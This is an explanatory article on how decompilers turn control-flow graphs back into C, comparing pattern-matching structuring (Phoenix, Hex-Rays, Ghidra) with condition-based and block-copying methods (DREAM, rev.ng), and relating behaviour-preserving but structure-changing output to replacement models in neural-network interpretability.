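# Decompilers that preserve behaviour but not source structure, and what they show about replacement models of neural networks

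## What compilation discards and what a decompiler has to choose

A compiler translates source code, which a programmer writes in a language such as C, into a binary, a file of machine code that a processor can run. A decompiler turns a binary into code that a person can read, usually in something close to C. Analysts use decompilers when they have no source code, for example to study malware, search a product for vulnerabilities or try to understand old software. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda et al., 2026) traces the field back to the 1960s, when such tools helped to move programs from one kind of machine to another. Two tools have shaped current practice. Hex-Rays is a commercial decompiler whose release in 2007 made C-like output the standard, and Ghidra was released as open source by the US National Security Agency in 2019.

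Decompiled code can behave exactly like the binary and still be organised differently from the code the programmer wrote. This happens even when the decompiler makes no mistake, because the compiler removes information and more than one source program fits what remains.

### From statements to jumps

Machine code has no nested statements, so the nesting in source code survives compilation only as a pattern of jumps. A processor runs instructions in the order they lie in memory until a jump sends it elsewhere, and a conditional jump does this only if a test has a certain result. A compiler turns an `if` statement into a test and a conditional jump that skips the code inside the `if`. A `while` loop becomes a test, a conditional jump past the end of the loop, the loop's body, and a jump back to the test. A `switch`, which picks one of several cases by the value of an expression, becomes a chain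 of comparisons or a jump through a table of addresses.

Shimane and colleagues report that a binary also lacks, or keeps only in part, variable names, function names, comments and most type information. *Behavioral Containment* (2026), a paper on matching source functions to binary ones, notes that the compiler replaces a named field in a data structure with a fixed offset in memory. For example, a point with two whole-number coordinates `x` and `y` becomes two numbers four bytes apart, the same layout as an array of two numbers. Inlining, an optimisation, copies the body of one function into another that calls it, so a single function in the binary may hold code from several functions in the source.

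The control-flow graph, or CFG, is what survives of the program's organisation. Its nodes are basic blocks, straight runs of instructions that execution enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. An edge joins two blocks if execution can pass directly from one to the other. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) describes a traditional decompiler as first decoding the instructions, building this graph, following the flow of data and inferring types. The next stage, control-flow structuring, turns the graph into `if`, `while`, `switch` and similar statements. Where the structuring algorithm finds no such form, it can always use `goto`, a C statement that jumps to a labelled line and so copies a machine-level jump into the readable code.

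### Two functions with one graph

The loss is easy to see in a small case. Here are two C functions that decide whether to open a door:

```c
void check_joined(int key, int code) {
    if (key && code)
        open_door();
    else
        sound_alarm();
}

void check_nested(int key, int code) {
    if (key) {
        if (code) {
            open_door();
            return;
        }
    }
    sound_alarm();
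}
```

In `check_joined` the programmer combined the two conditions with `&&` ("and") and wrote the alarm as the alternative. In `check_nested` one condition sits inside the other, an early `return` ends the successful case, and there is no `else` at all. C evaluates the right-hand side of `&&` only if the left-hand side is true, so a compiler that translates either function statement by statement arrives at the same five blocks:

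```
A:  test key;   if zero, jump to D
B:  test code;  if zero, jump to D
C:  call open_door;  jump to E
D:  call sound_alarm
E:  return
```

The graph has six edges: A to B, A to D, B to C, B to D, C to E and D to E. None of them records an `&&`, an `else` or a level of nesting. Code with two `goto` statements that both lead to the alarm would produce the same graph. Someone with only the binary can work out exactly when the door opens, but not which of these versions the programmer wrote.

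Compilation is thus many-to-one, so a binary alone does not determine its original source. *Superset Decompilation* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds the same property at several steps of compilation. Many variables share one processor register, distinct variables share locations in a function's stack memory, and jumps replace structured statements. The paper treats decompilation as inference from incomplete evidence. Sometimes the evidence is elsewhere in the program. For example, a comparison several instructions later may show whether a number can be negative. In other cases, such as the choice between `check_joined` and `check_nested`, several readings remain possible however much of the program one examines. A programmer's habits elsewhere in the binary might make one version likelier, but that guess would rest on knowledge of how people write code, since the function's graph fits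 both versions equally well.

### What equivalence means for control flow

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs on every input in a stated domain. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs, so work on structuring often uses a narrower definition based only on control flow, which requires the same actions to run in the same order under the same conditions. `check_joined` and `check_nested` are equivalent in this sense because both sound the alarm if the key is missing or the code is wrong, and open the door otherwise.

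*CF-GKAT* (Zhang, Kappé and colleagues, 2025) presents an algebraic system and a tool that check this property for programs with loops, `break`, `return` and `goto`. The tool treats almost every action and test as an opaque symbol, which keeps the check fast but makes it miss equivalences that depend on what an action computes.

Their case study comes from GNU Coreutils, a collection of standard command-line programs. They took a function that searches for the factors of a number and replaced its actions and tests with numbered calls, so that they could match them before and after decompilation. Then they compiled the function and ran Ghidra on the result. Ghidra's version had three more gotos and three more labels than the source, but the equivalence-checking tool confirmed in a fraction of a second that the two had equivalent control flow. The researchers had to tidy some of Ghidra's output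 by hand before the check. The example shows that a working decompiler can preserve the behaviour of real code while changing its structure, though one function cannot show how often this happens.

Decompilers may not preserve behaviour, though. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a bug in Ghidra while testing a faster checker in *Outrunning Big KATs*. The fact that decompiled code compiles is also weak evidence that it behaves like the original. Liu and colleagues' decompiler, Manifold, produced code that compiled for 93 per cent of Coreutils, but that code passed only 7 per cent of the Coreutils test suite.

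The definition also needs care with programs that never stop. The check in *CF-GKAT* compares only runs that finish, so it counts a loop that repeats one action forever as equivalent to a loop that repeats a different action forever. A later paper also called *CF-GKAT* (Van Koevering, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter notion that distinguishes the two loops. An analyst would want the stricter notion for a server or an operating system, which people expect to run indefinitely.

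### The preference that a structuring algorithm adds

If several programs fit one graph, they are all correct, so the structuring algorithm needs another rule to choose among them. Behner, Enders and Padilla (2025), in *SoK*, a systematization of knowledge about control-flow structuring, show how far the results diverge. They gave several decompilers a function that takes two inputs and prints 1, 3, 5, 6 if both equal one; 1, 2, 5, 6 if only the first does; and 1, 2, 4, 6 otherwise. The block that prints 5 is awkward to structure because execution can reach it by two routes.

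Hex-Rays and Ghidra wrote the block once and used a `goto` to skip it when the function should print 4. Two research decompilers, DREAM and dewolf, avoided the `goto` by testing the first input a second time. The commercial tool Binary Ninja and the research system SAILR copied the block into both places where the function needs it. An analyst has to follow a jump in the first version, recognise a repeated condition in the second, and compare two copies of the block in the third. Repeating the test gives the right answer here because the first input keeps its value between the two tests, and Behner and colleagues point out that the output would be wrong if it did not.

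A decompiler can also handle a difficult region by inventing a structural variable, which records where control should go next. Behner and colleagues observe that any control-flow graph can be written with gotos alone or with structural variables alone. The second claim rests on a classical result by Böhm and Jacopini, who showed that a single `while` loop is enough for any control flow if the program may use extra variables. Zhang, Kappé and colleagues confirmed with their tool that a small program with gotos, a version with `while` and `break`, and a single-loop version of this kind all have the same traces. A decompiler could therefore correctly write every function as one large loop around a state variable, but the output would be almost useless to a reader.

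So every practical algorithm embodies a preference, whether or not its designers state it. It may favour few gotos or none, short code without duplicates, shallow nesting, or statements that resemble what programmers typically write. These aims conflict, since the usual way to remove a `goto` is to add code, conditions or variables. Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, argue for judging a decompiler by how closely its output matches the original source rather than by whether it eliminates gotos. That goal makes sense only because the source is a definite text that somebody wrote. An algorithm that pursues it still needs knowledge about programmers and compilers that the graph does not contain.

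Developers have mostly written these preferences as explicit rules. Some algorithms compare parts of the graph with known patterns, and others use general properties of a region, such as a single point of entry. Machine learning has spread through other parts of decompilation, especially recovering names, but Shimane and colleagues found that classical methods still dominate structuring. Structuring is therefore convenient for studying the problem, because a reader can trace a particular `goto` or duplicate to the rule that produced it.

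### Replacement models of neural networks

A similar gap between behaviour and organisation may exist in neural networks. Each layer of a network transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. In a language model, the last layer predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Single activations are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to many unrelated concepts.

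Researchers therefore look for features, units of description that a person can make sense of. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), examines a model that completes the acronym of an invented body, the National Digital Analytics Group. It reports features for the words of the name, features for saying a word's first letter in the right position, and features that promote the answer "DAG". Such features are sparse, meaning only a few are active at once. On the order of a hundred were active at each token, while the full sets that the researchers trained for a small 18-layer model held between 300,000 and 10 million.

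To obtain the features, researchers train a second network to imitate the first. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active layer trained to predict a network layer's output from that layer's input, with a penalty for using many features. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads at one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the language models that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the transcoders replace the multilayer perceptron in each layer and leave the attention component, which moves information between tokens, unchanged. The resulting network is called a replacement model.

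Unlike the output of a behaviour-preserving decompiler, a replacement model does not fully reproduce the original's behaviour. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. The set included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure leaves out the easiest cases. Closer imitation would not show that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the replacement "may use different mechanisms from the underlying model", and they use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the two respond when an experimenter disturbs their internal activity.

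Decompiled code can behave the same as its source but be organised differently. An analyst loses time when the structure is odd, but can still learn what the program does. A replacement model might likewise match a network's outputs using a mechanism that the network does not use. Researchers usually read a replacement model to learn how the network arrives at its answer, so such a model would give them a wrong account.

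## Structuring by matching known patterns

The most common way to structure a control-flow graph, called structural analysis, is to look for small parts of the graph whose shape matches a C statement. Compiler researchers developed it to speed up data-flow analysis, which works out how information can travel through a program. In *Dream Decompiler*, Yakdan (2015) credits the method to Sharir's 1980 work. Decompiler developers later adapted it. Hex-Rays and Ghidra both match patterns, as do six of the ten decompilers that Behner and colleagues compared.

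### Collapsing a graph to one node

The algorithm starts with a list of patterns. The pattern for an `if` with an `else` is a diamond, in which one block branches to two others and both continue to the same block. In the pattern for a `while` loop, a test has one edge into the loop's body and one out of the loop, and the body leads back to the test. In a sequence, one block leads only to a second, and nothing else leads to the second.

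The algorithm visits the nodes in post-order, each node after its descendants, so it works from inner statements to outer ones. At each node, it compares the surrounding part of the graph with its list of patterns. If a pattern fits, the algorithm replaces the matching nodes with a single node, labels that node with the statement it stands for, and continues on the smaller graph. It finishes when one node is left.

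Yakdan, Eschweiler and colleagues (2015), in *No More Gotos*, the paper that introduced DREAM, give an example with two tests, `c1` and `c2`, and two blocks of ordinary code, `n1` and `n2`:

```
c1:  if true, go to c2;  otherwise go to n2
c2:  if true, go to n2;  otherwise go to n1
n1:  go to c2
n2:  end
```

The first match is at `c2`. Execution goes from `c2` to `n1` and back until `c2` is true, so the two nodes fit the `while` pattern and the algorithm collapses them into one node. Now `c1` leads to this loop if it is true and to `n2` otherwise, and the loop itself leads to `n2`. That is the pattern for an `if` without an `else`, so `c1` and the loop become one node too. This node and `n2` form a sequence, and collapsing the sequence leaves a single node. The labels collected along the way give the code:

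```c
if (c1) {
    while (!c2) {
        n1;
    }
}
n2;
```

### Removing an edge when nothing matches

A small change to the door-opening function from the previous section produces a graph that no such pattern fits. Suppose the function also makes a log entry when the key is missing:

```
A:  test key;   if zero, jump to L
B:  test code;  if zero, jump to D
C:  call open_door;  jump to E
L:  call log_missing_key
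D:  call sound_alarm
E:  return
```

Yakdan and colleagues use a graph of this shape to show where structural analysis fails. B cannot start an `if` with an `else`, with C and D as its branches, because D can also be entered from L. A cannot start one either, because one of its branches contains B, which has an edge to D on the other branch. Many decompilers also have patterns for compound conditions such as `key && code`. Such a pattern would fit the original function, where failing either test led straight to the alarm, but here one of those two routes passes through L.

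The algorithm can get past this by edge virtualization. It deletes the edge from B to D, puts a label at the start of D, and records that B must jump to that label if the code is wrong. B now leads only to C, and L leads only to D. These two sequences form the branches of an ordinary `if` with an `else`:

```c
if (key) {
    if (!code)
        goto alarm;
    open_door();
} else {
    log_missing_key();
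alarm:
    sound_alarm();
}
```

The behaviour is unchanged, since the `goto` does what the deleted edge did. Deleting the edge from L to D instead would also have worked, and would have put the `goto` in the other branch. The programmer may have written neither version. The source could have been two `if` statements, one that logs a missing key and one that opens the door if `key && code` and otherwise sounds the alarm. An optimising compiler can skip the second test of the key when the first has already failed, which produces the same graph. In that case the `goto` is spurious, meaning nothing in the source corresponds to it.

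### What Phoenix changed

*Native x86 Decompilation Using Semantics-Preserving Structural Analysis and Iterative Control-Flow Structuring* (Schwartz, Lee and colleagues, 2013) presented Phoenix, a decompiler that improved structural analysis in two ways.

The first concerns what happens after a failed match. Earlier algorithms wrote the whole affected part of the program with gotos. In the doctoral thesis *Abstraction Recovery for Scalable Static Binary Analysis*, Schwartz (2014) explains that even a `break` could cause this, because it gives a loop a second exit that the `while` pattern does not allow. In a talk on the same work, Schwartz showed a short `while` loop with one `break` that came out as four labelled lines and a set of jumps. Phoenix instead removes the edge that represents the `break`, matches the rest as a normal loop, and writes the removed edge as `break` in the output.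 It repeats this as often as necessary, a process that Schwartz and colleagues call iterative refinement. Adding a jump can reduce the total number of jumps, because it lets the algorithm recover the statements around it.

Phoenix first tries to repair regions that look like a `switch` or a loop but have extra edges. If a whole pass over the graph makes no progress, it removes an edge as a last resort. Where possible, it picks an edge between two nodes where neither dominates the other. One node dominates another if every route from the start of the function to the second passes through the first. In the door example, the edges from B to D and from L to D both qualify, so this rule does not determine which branch gets the `goto`.

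The second change made structuring semantics-preserving, so that every step leaves a program that behaves like the original. Structural analysis had not needed this property in compilers, where it only had to summarise which parts of a program could follow which. Schwartz's thesis describes a loop that tests whether `x` is 1 and then whether `y` is 2, and leaves by a different exit in each case. The older pattern collapses the loop into a node with two exits, labelled `x = 1` and `y = 2`. If both are true, the original program always takes the first exit, but the collapsed node allows either. The next step then wrongly matches the node and its two exits to an `if` with an `else`.

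Phoenix avoids the error by turning such exits into `break` or `goto` statements inside the loop before it collapses anything. It checks conditions as well as shapes. For example, a `switch` with cases for 2 and 3 can form a diamond, but Phoenix does not treat it as an `if`-`else` because the two conditions are not opposites.

### How well Phoenix worked

Schwartz and colleagues tested Phoenix on 107 programs from GNU Coreutils. Neither Phoenix nor Hex-Rays could handle every function, so they rebuilt each program from decompiled functions where possible and used the original source for the rest. They considered a program correct only if it passed all its tests in the Coreutils suite. To compare structure, they counted gotos in the 8,676 functions that both decompilers turned into recompilable code. They also switched off individual parts of Phoenix to measure what each contributed.

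| Decompiler | Correct programs, out of 107 | Gotos in 8,676 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 60 | 40 |
| Phoenix with the older patterns | 46 | not reported |
| Phoenix without its new rule for loops | not reported | 73 |
| Phoenix without iterative refinement | not reported | 1,229 |
| Hex-Rays | 28 | 51 |

Structuring accounts for only part of the difference between 60 and 28. A program can also fail because the decompiler has misjudged its variables or types, and the researchers traced most of Phoenix's failures to type recovery. The developers of Hex-Rays did not intend its output to be compiled, so the researchers first had to convert it to standard C. Two of the 28 correct Hex-Rays programs passed only because they contained no decompiled code. Comparing Phoenix with a version of itself that used the older patterns gives better evidence about structuring. The version with the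 older patterns produced 14 fewer correct programs, so the errors those patterns allowed did affect real software.

Schwartz and colleagues claim in their abstract that Phoenix recovers 30 times more structure than existing algorithms in the literature. They based this figure on a version of Phoenix without iterative refinement, which stood in for the earlier algorithms and produced 1,229 gotos. Hex-Rays produced only 51, and they suspected that it already used something similar to iterative refinement.

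Both totals are low partly because the researchers left out functions that either decompiler could not handle, which may well have been the harder ones. By contrast, Yakdan and colleagues found 1,571 gotos in the output of a later version of Hex-Rays for one sample of the Zeus malware family, or one for every 32 lines of code. The sample had only 997 functions with more than one basic block.

### Why the list of patterns stays incomplete

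A decompiler's developers can always add another pattern, but Behner and colleagues argue that they cannot in practice list them all. C has a fixed number of control statements, but compilers can translate each into many different graphs. Obfuscators, which disguise a program to make analysis harder, add still more. A graph that matches no known pattern may therefore still have a structured form.

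One of their examples is a function that prints 1, uses a `switch` to decide what to print next, and then prints 9. The `switch` has cases for 2 to 6 and for 125, plus a default. In the compiled function, a jump table handles 2 to 6 and a separate comparison handles 125. Several tests can now lead to the default block, including the comparison with 125 and a check for values below 2.

The decompiler dewolf, which does not depend on a fixed list of patterns, recovered a single `switch` like the one in the source. The three pattern-matching decompilers did not:

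- Hex-Rays wrote a `switch` for 2 to 6 and an `if` for 125, with two gotos to the default block.
- Ghidra copied no code and used several gotos.
- SAILR avoided gotos by copying the default block and the `return`, but it also separated 125 from the other cases.

SAILR's output shows that code without gotos can still be missing a statement from the source. Its structuring algorithm builds on that of Phoenix, which already had a pattern for a jump table with a separate check for default values. The extra case for 125 was enough to make the graph differ from that pattern. Behner and colleagues explain that copying the default block breaks up the larger `switch`, which also includes 125. The copy looks sensible at first because it gives the cases from 2 to 6 a complete `switch` of their own. An algorithm that structures one small region at a time cannot detect the problem when it makes the copy.

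Pattern matching remains popular partly because it is fast. Behner and colleagues ran ten decompilers on 1,000 functions from malware, with a five-minute limit per function. Hex-Rays timed out on 2.1 per cent of them and Ghidra on 1.2 per cent, although Ghidra failed on another 24.3 per cent for other reasons. An analyst may prefer code with some unnecessary gotos to a long wait that might produce none.

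### Which blocks belong to a loop

Loops raise a further problem, because the graph does not settle which blocks the programmer wrote inside them. The usual definition starts with an edge that leads back to a test or other block at the top of the loop. The loop then consists of that top block and every block that can reach the returning edge without passing through the top again. This leaves out code that runs just before a `break`, as in this function, which is similar to one that Schwartz and colleagues use:

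```c
while (tries) {
    if (found) {
        report();
        break;
    }
    found = search();
    tries--;
}
finish();
```

Execution never returns to the top of the loop after `report()`, so by the usual definition `report()` is outside the loop. An early version of Phoenix followed this definition and put such blocks after the function's `return`, so each block needed two gotos, one to reach it and one to come back.

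Schwartz and colleagues therefore added to the loop the blocks that its top dominates, unless execution can also reach them from the code after the loop without going through the top again. This rule puts `report()` inside the loop and `finish()` outside it. The change cut Phoenix's gotos from 73 to 40.

To apply the rule, an algorithm must first choose the block that comes after the loop. Phoenix looks for an exit at the top of the loop, then for one at the bottom, and otherwise picks any exit. Yakdan and colleagues object that this can go wrong for endless loops with several `break` statements, where no exit at the top or bottom leads directly to the code that follows. DREAM starts by treating every block that an exit leads to as a candidate. It moves a candidate into the loop if the top of the loop dominates it and all its incoming edges come from the loop. It stops when only one candidate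 remains or it can move no more. A newly added block may have several exits of its own, and Behner and colleagues note that the loop can end up with more possible successors than it had at the start.

Nested loops are harder still if both return to the same test. Behner and colleagues tried decompilers on a function whose source had such a pair. DREAM and dewolf recovered the two loops. SAILR, Binary Ninja and rev.ng, another research decompiler, produced one endless loop with an `if` that selected one of the two bodies on each pass, while Ghidra used gotos. A programmer could also have written the single loop, which can compile to the same graph as the nested pair.

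## Structuring without gotos

A pattern-matching decompiler writes a `goto` when part of a graph matches none of its patterns. DREAM, the decompiler that Yakdan and colleagues built for malware analysis, uses the conditions under which execution reaches each block instead of a list of patterns. Those conditions reflect how the code is nested, since a block inside `if (key)` runs only if the key is present, and one in the matching `else` only if it is missing. Two graphs with different jumps can give their blocks the same conditions, in which case DREAM can write the same statements for both.

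The method applies to any part of a graph with one entry and one successor. Like a pattern-matching algorithm, DREAM visits nodes in post-order, so it reaches inner statements before outer ones. At each node, it takes the group of nodes dominated by that node. If the group has at most one successor, DREAM structures the whole group at once and collapses it into a single node. Otherwise it moves on, and the group later becomes part of a larger one.

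### From conditions to statements

The door-opening function with a log entry, which forced pattern matching to use a `goto`, shows how this works. Block A tests the key, B tests the code, C opens the door, L logs a missing key, D sounds the alarm and E returns. Execution can reach D from either B or L.

DREAM first puts the blocks in topological order, so that each block comes after every block that can lead to it. A, B, L, C, D, E is one such order. It then works out each block's reaching condition, which is the logical condition under which execution, starting from the head of the region, arrives at that block. The head's own condition is always true. For any other block, DREAM takes each predecessor in turn, joins the predecessor's condition to the condition on the connecting edge with AND, and joins the results with OR:

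```
R(n) = OR, over every predecessor p of n, of ( R(p) AND T(p, n) )
```

Here `R(n)` is the reaching condition of block `n`, and `T(p, n)` is the condition on the edge from `p` to `n`, which is simply true for an unconditional jump. Because of the topological order, the conditions of all predecessors are ready when DREAM needs them. For the door function they are:

```
R(A) = true
R(B) = key
R(L) = !key
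R(C) = key && code
R(D) = (key && !code) || !key   =  !(key && code)
R(E) = true
```

DREAM now writes one statement for each block of ordinary code, in topological order, and guards it with the block's condition:

```c
if (!key)            log_missing_key();
if (key && code)     open_door();
if (!(key && code))  sound_alarm();
return;
```

This version already behaves correctly and has no `goto`, but it repeats its tests. The remaining steps group the guarded statements into something more readable. DREAM starts with pairs whose conditions are opposites. The door and the alarm form such a pair, so they become the two branches of an `if` with an `else`:

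```c
if (!key)
    log_missing_key();
if (key && code)
    open_door();
else
    sound_alarm();
return;
```

If no opposites are left, DREAM looks for a condition that several guards share. Given the guards `x && y` and `x && z`, it writes one `if (x)` around both statements and keeps `y` and `z` as the inner guards. It repeats this within each new group, which restores nesting.

DREAM recognises a `switch` from a set of guards that compare one variable with different constants. If one block runs when `x` is 1 and a later block runs when `x` is 1 or 2, DREAM infers that the first case has no `break` and continues into the second. The comparisons can come from a jump table or from separate tests, which probably explains why dewolf, which builds on DREAM's method, could join the case for 125 to the others in the previous section's example. Lastly, DREAM groups blocks into a chain of `else if`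 branches when they cannot lead to one another and their conditions together cover every possibility, so the final branch needs no condition.

For the door function, DREAM produces the version with two `if` statements that the previous section gave as a possible source. It would produce the same code for any source with this graph, including one with a `goto`. Without the log entry, the guards on the door and the alarm would still be opposites, so DREAM would write `check_joined` from the first section even if the programmer had written `check_nested`. The algorithm is therefore biased towards combined conditions, although it uses no patterns.

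### When a repeated test is unsafe

The new version tests the key twice, which is safe only if nothing between the two tests, such as the call to `log_missing_key`, can change `key`.

DREAM therefore looks for conditions that appear more than once in its output and checks whether a variable in them might change between uses. Assigning to the variable, using it in a function call and taking its address all count as possible changes. Addresses need special care because a program can take one early and use it to change the variable much later. If DREAM finds a possible change, it saves the result of the first test in a Boolean variable and uses that saved result afterwards.

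radare's *GSoC 2018* (2018), which describes an independent implementation of the algorithm, gives an example with the same shape as the door function. There the first test is itself a function call, so repeating it would run the function twice. The output stores the result in a variable called `c0` and refers to `c0` both times.

### Loops

The blocks in a loop have no topological order, because each block in the cycle can lead to every other. DREAM therefore treats the loop body as a region without a cycle. It first determines which blocks belong to the loop and which block follows it, then writes every edge to the following block as a `break`. It structures the body as described above and places it inside an endless loop, `while (1)`.

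DREAM then applies a set of rules to turn the endless loop into a more specific one. If the body begins with `if (done) break;`, DREAM removes that line and writes `while (!done)`. If the body ends with that line, DREAM writes a `do`-`while` loop instead, which tests its condition after each pass.

Another rule applies if the body is an `if` with an `else` and only one branch contains a `break`. Take this loop:

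```c
while (1) {
    if (waiting) {
        wait();
    } else {
        work();
        if (finished)
            break;
    }
}
```

As long as `waiting` is true, nothing happens except repeated calls to `wait`. DREAM therefore makes that branch an inner loop, and the `break` that now ends the outer body turns the outer loop into a `do`-`while`:

```c
do {
    while (waiting)
        wait();
    work();
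} while (!finished);
```

DREAM correctly recovered the pair of nested loops in the last example of the previous section because of this rule. If the programmer had written a single loop, the rule would have introduced an inner loop that was not in the source.

Working from conditions can also simplify loops that pattern matching handles badly. Yakdan and colleagues wrote a small function with two counters, `a` and `b`. If `a` is greater than 1, its loop continues while `b` is at most 10. Otherwise, it continues while `b` is at most 100. Hex-Rays produced a `while` loop with one `goto` out of the loop and another back into the middle of it. DREAM put both cases into the condition of a single `while` loop.

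### Structural variables

Some loops have several entries or lead to several different blocks, and a C loop cannot do either without help. DREAM handles these with structural variables. Behner and colleagues illustrate this with two nested loops in which one test in the inner loop leaves both loops at once. DREAM and dewolf produced code like this:

```c
print(1);
while (a <= 99) {
    print(2);
    while (true) {
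        if (b > 19) {
            leave = 0;
            break;
        }
        print(3);
        if (c <= 49) {
            leave = 1;
            break;
        }
        print(4);
    }
    if (leave)
        break;
}
print(5);
```

A C `break` leaves only the innermost loop, so the decompiled code sets a flag before the `break` and tests it just outside that loop. The graph had an edge from the test of `c` straight to block 5, and the decompiled code stores that edge's information in the flag. Ghidra used a single `goto` to block 5 instead. Binary Ninja, Hex-Rays and SAILR copied block 5 and the `return` into the inner loop.

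Behner and colleagues think a `goto` suits this case far better, because leaving an inner loop is an accepted use of it. A reader of DREAM's version has to work out what the `leave` flag means, though it describes only the decompiler's own bookkeeping. But a flag keeps the code nested, while a `goto` may send the reader to a distant part of the function.

When a loop has several entries, DREAM numbers them and stores the number of the one taken in a variable before the loop starts. Tests at the top of the loop then send execution to the matching block. The normal entry is zero, and the code resets the variable to zero after any other entry so that the next pass runs normally. A loop that began as `while (c)` may become `while (c || i != 0)`, where `i` is the variable.

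These additions let DREAM avoid gotos on every graph. Earlier research had traced all unstructured control flow to five basic shapes: a branch with an abnormal path, a loop with several exits, a loop with several entries, overlapping loops, and parallel loops that share a head. The door function with the log entry is an example of the first. DREAM can structure all five, and it reduces overlapping and parallel loops to loops with several entries or exits.

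### Copying blocks

A decompiler can also avoid gotos by copying code. Gussoni, Di Federico and colleagues (2020) built this approach into the decompiler rev.ng and described it in *A Comb for Decompiled C Code*. They call the main step combing because it separates tangled paths.

The slides for rev.ng's talk *A Comb for Decompiled C Code* (2020) give the rule for copying blocks. For each test, the algorithm finds the block where the two routes out of the test must meet again. The test must dominate every block between itself and that meeting point, so the algorithm copies any of those blocks that execution can reach without passing through the test.

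In the door function with the log entry, the routes out of B, which tests the code, meet again at the `return`. The alarm lies between them, but B does not dominate it, because execution can also arrive from the log entry. Combing therefore gives each route an alarm of its own:

```c
if (key) {
    if (code)
        open_door();
    else
        sound_alarm();
} else {
    log_missing_key();
    sound_alarm();
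}
return;
```

A later step removes some of the copies. If the function had no log entry, combing would still produce two copies of the alarm, one for a wrong code and one for a missing key. The algorithm records which copies came from the same block, so it could detect that both failures lead to the same action and merge the nested statements into `if (key && code)` with one `else`. It cannot do this here because only one of the two routes makes a log entry.

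On Coreutils, the amount of copied code depended on the compiler's optimisation level. The table gives rev.ng's own figures for four levels, from none (`-O0`) to the most aggressive (`-O3`). Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, and IDA is the program that hosts the Hex-Rays decompiler.

| Optimisation | Code size in rev.ng, relative to the original | Extra complexity, rev.ng | Extra complexity, IDA | Extra complexity, Ghidra |
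|---|---|---|---|---|
| `-O0` | 1.07 | 11% | 12% | 16% |
| `-O1` | 1.10 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| `-O2` | 1.15 | 36% | 60% | 72% |
| `-O3` | 1.32 | 78% | 86% | 94% |

Gussoni and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method introduces 40 to 50 per cent less extra complexity than other decompilers. The results at `-O2` match this claim, but at `-O3` the reduction was only 9 per cent compared with IDA and 17 per cent compared with Ghidra. rev.ng produced no gotos at any level, while IDA and Ghidra produced between 1,010 and 2,622.

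Even when the average increase is only 7 to 32 per cent, some functions can become very long, because combing may copy regions that it has already collapsed, and these can contain whole loops. To limit this, rev.ng sometimes copies a path that leads to the end of the function before combing, so that fewer blocks need copying later. In *dewolf*, Enders, Behner and colleagues (2022) still rejected combing as a basis for their decompiler because it could duplicate large blocks. They adopted DREAM's algorithm, which copies no code, and left open the possibility of adding selected copies later.

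### Costs in practice

DREAM avoids duplicating code, but its conditions are longer. Because it also rules out gotos, it may have to treat a large part of a function as one region, sometimes with more than 100 nodes. The reaching conditions grow with the region, and Behner and colleagues report that simplifying them took so long that some functions still had not decompiled after several hours. Large functions are common in malware, and about 70 per cent of the samples in Malpedia, a malware collection, have at least one function with 100 nodes or more.

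In Behner and colleagues' timed test of ten decompilers, DREAM timed out on 19.5 per cent of functions and dewolf on 21.1 per cent, far more than Hex-Rays or Ghidra. These figures do not isolate the effect of the algorithm. Phoenix, which matches patterns, timed out on 20.5 per cent, and Behner and colleagues point out that the versions of Phoenix, SAILR and DREAM they tested are written in Python. rev.ng produced output for fewer than 3 per cent of the functions, but it can only decompile whole binaries.

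A decompiler can use reaching conditions and still produce some gotos. Up to version 4.0, Binary Ninja's decompiler used an algorithm called condition graph resolution, which Binary Ninja (2024) describes as similar to DREAM's. According to Behner and colleagues, that version stayed practical by using gotos when conditions became too complex. The newer version combines gotos, copied code and repeated tests.

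Readers may also accept large changes to the structure. Enders and colleagues ran three surveys, which received 135 complete responses in total. In the last survey, more than four in five participants ranked dewolf's output above that of the other decompilers. The researchers conclude that decompilers need not follow the structure suggested by the machine code. However, dewolf's own developers ran the comparison, and it covered only one function. It also measured which output people preferred to read, and people can prefer output that doesn't resemble the source.

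### Equivalent code and a single edit

Running the program cannot reveal whether a decompiler used a `goto`, a repeated test or a copied block, provided that each version is correct. Changing the program can. The function from the first section that prints a series of numbers is small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, `a1` and `a2`. Its graph, which Behner and colleagues give alongside the outputs of several decompilers, works as follows:

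```
print 1
if a1 and a2 are both 1:  print 3, then go to block 5
otherwise:                print 2, then test a1 again
                          if a1 is 1, go to block 5
                          otherwise, go to block 4
block 4:                  print 4, then go to block 6
block 5:                  print 5, then go to block 6
block 6:                  print 6
```

Let A stand for `a1 == 1` and B for `a2 == 1`, and call each block by the number it prints. The formula for reaching conditions gives:

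```
R(3) = A && B
R(2) = !(A && B)
R(5) = (A && B) || (!(A && B) && A)   =  A
R(4) = !(A && B) && !A                =  !A
```

Before simplification, the condition for block 5 has one part for each route to it. The part `A && B` describes the direct route from block 3, and `!(A && B) && A` describes the route through block 2 and the second test of `a1`. If A is false, neither part holds. If A is true, exactly one holds, depending on B. The whole condition is therefore equivalent to A and can be simplified to it, but A does not show which route execution took.

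DREAM then finds two pairs of opposites. Blocks 3 and 2 form one `if` with an `else`, and blocks 5 and 4 form another:

```c
print(1);
if (a1 == 1 && a2 == 1)
    print(3);
else
    print(2);
if (a1 == 1)
    print(5);
else
    print(4);
print(6);
```

Hex-Rays and Ghidra kept the route in the layout of the code:

```c
print(1);
if (a1 == 1 && a2 == 1) {
    print(3);
} else {
    print(2);
    if (a1 != 1) {
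        print(4);
        goto last;
    }
}
print(5);
last:
print(6);
```

These two programs print the same numbers for every pair of inputs. Now suppose that someone adds the line `a1 = 0;` directly after `print(3)` in both, and runs them with both inputs equal to 1:

| Version | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| With a `goto` | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| With a repeated test | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 4, 6 |

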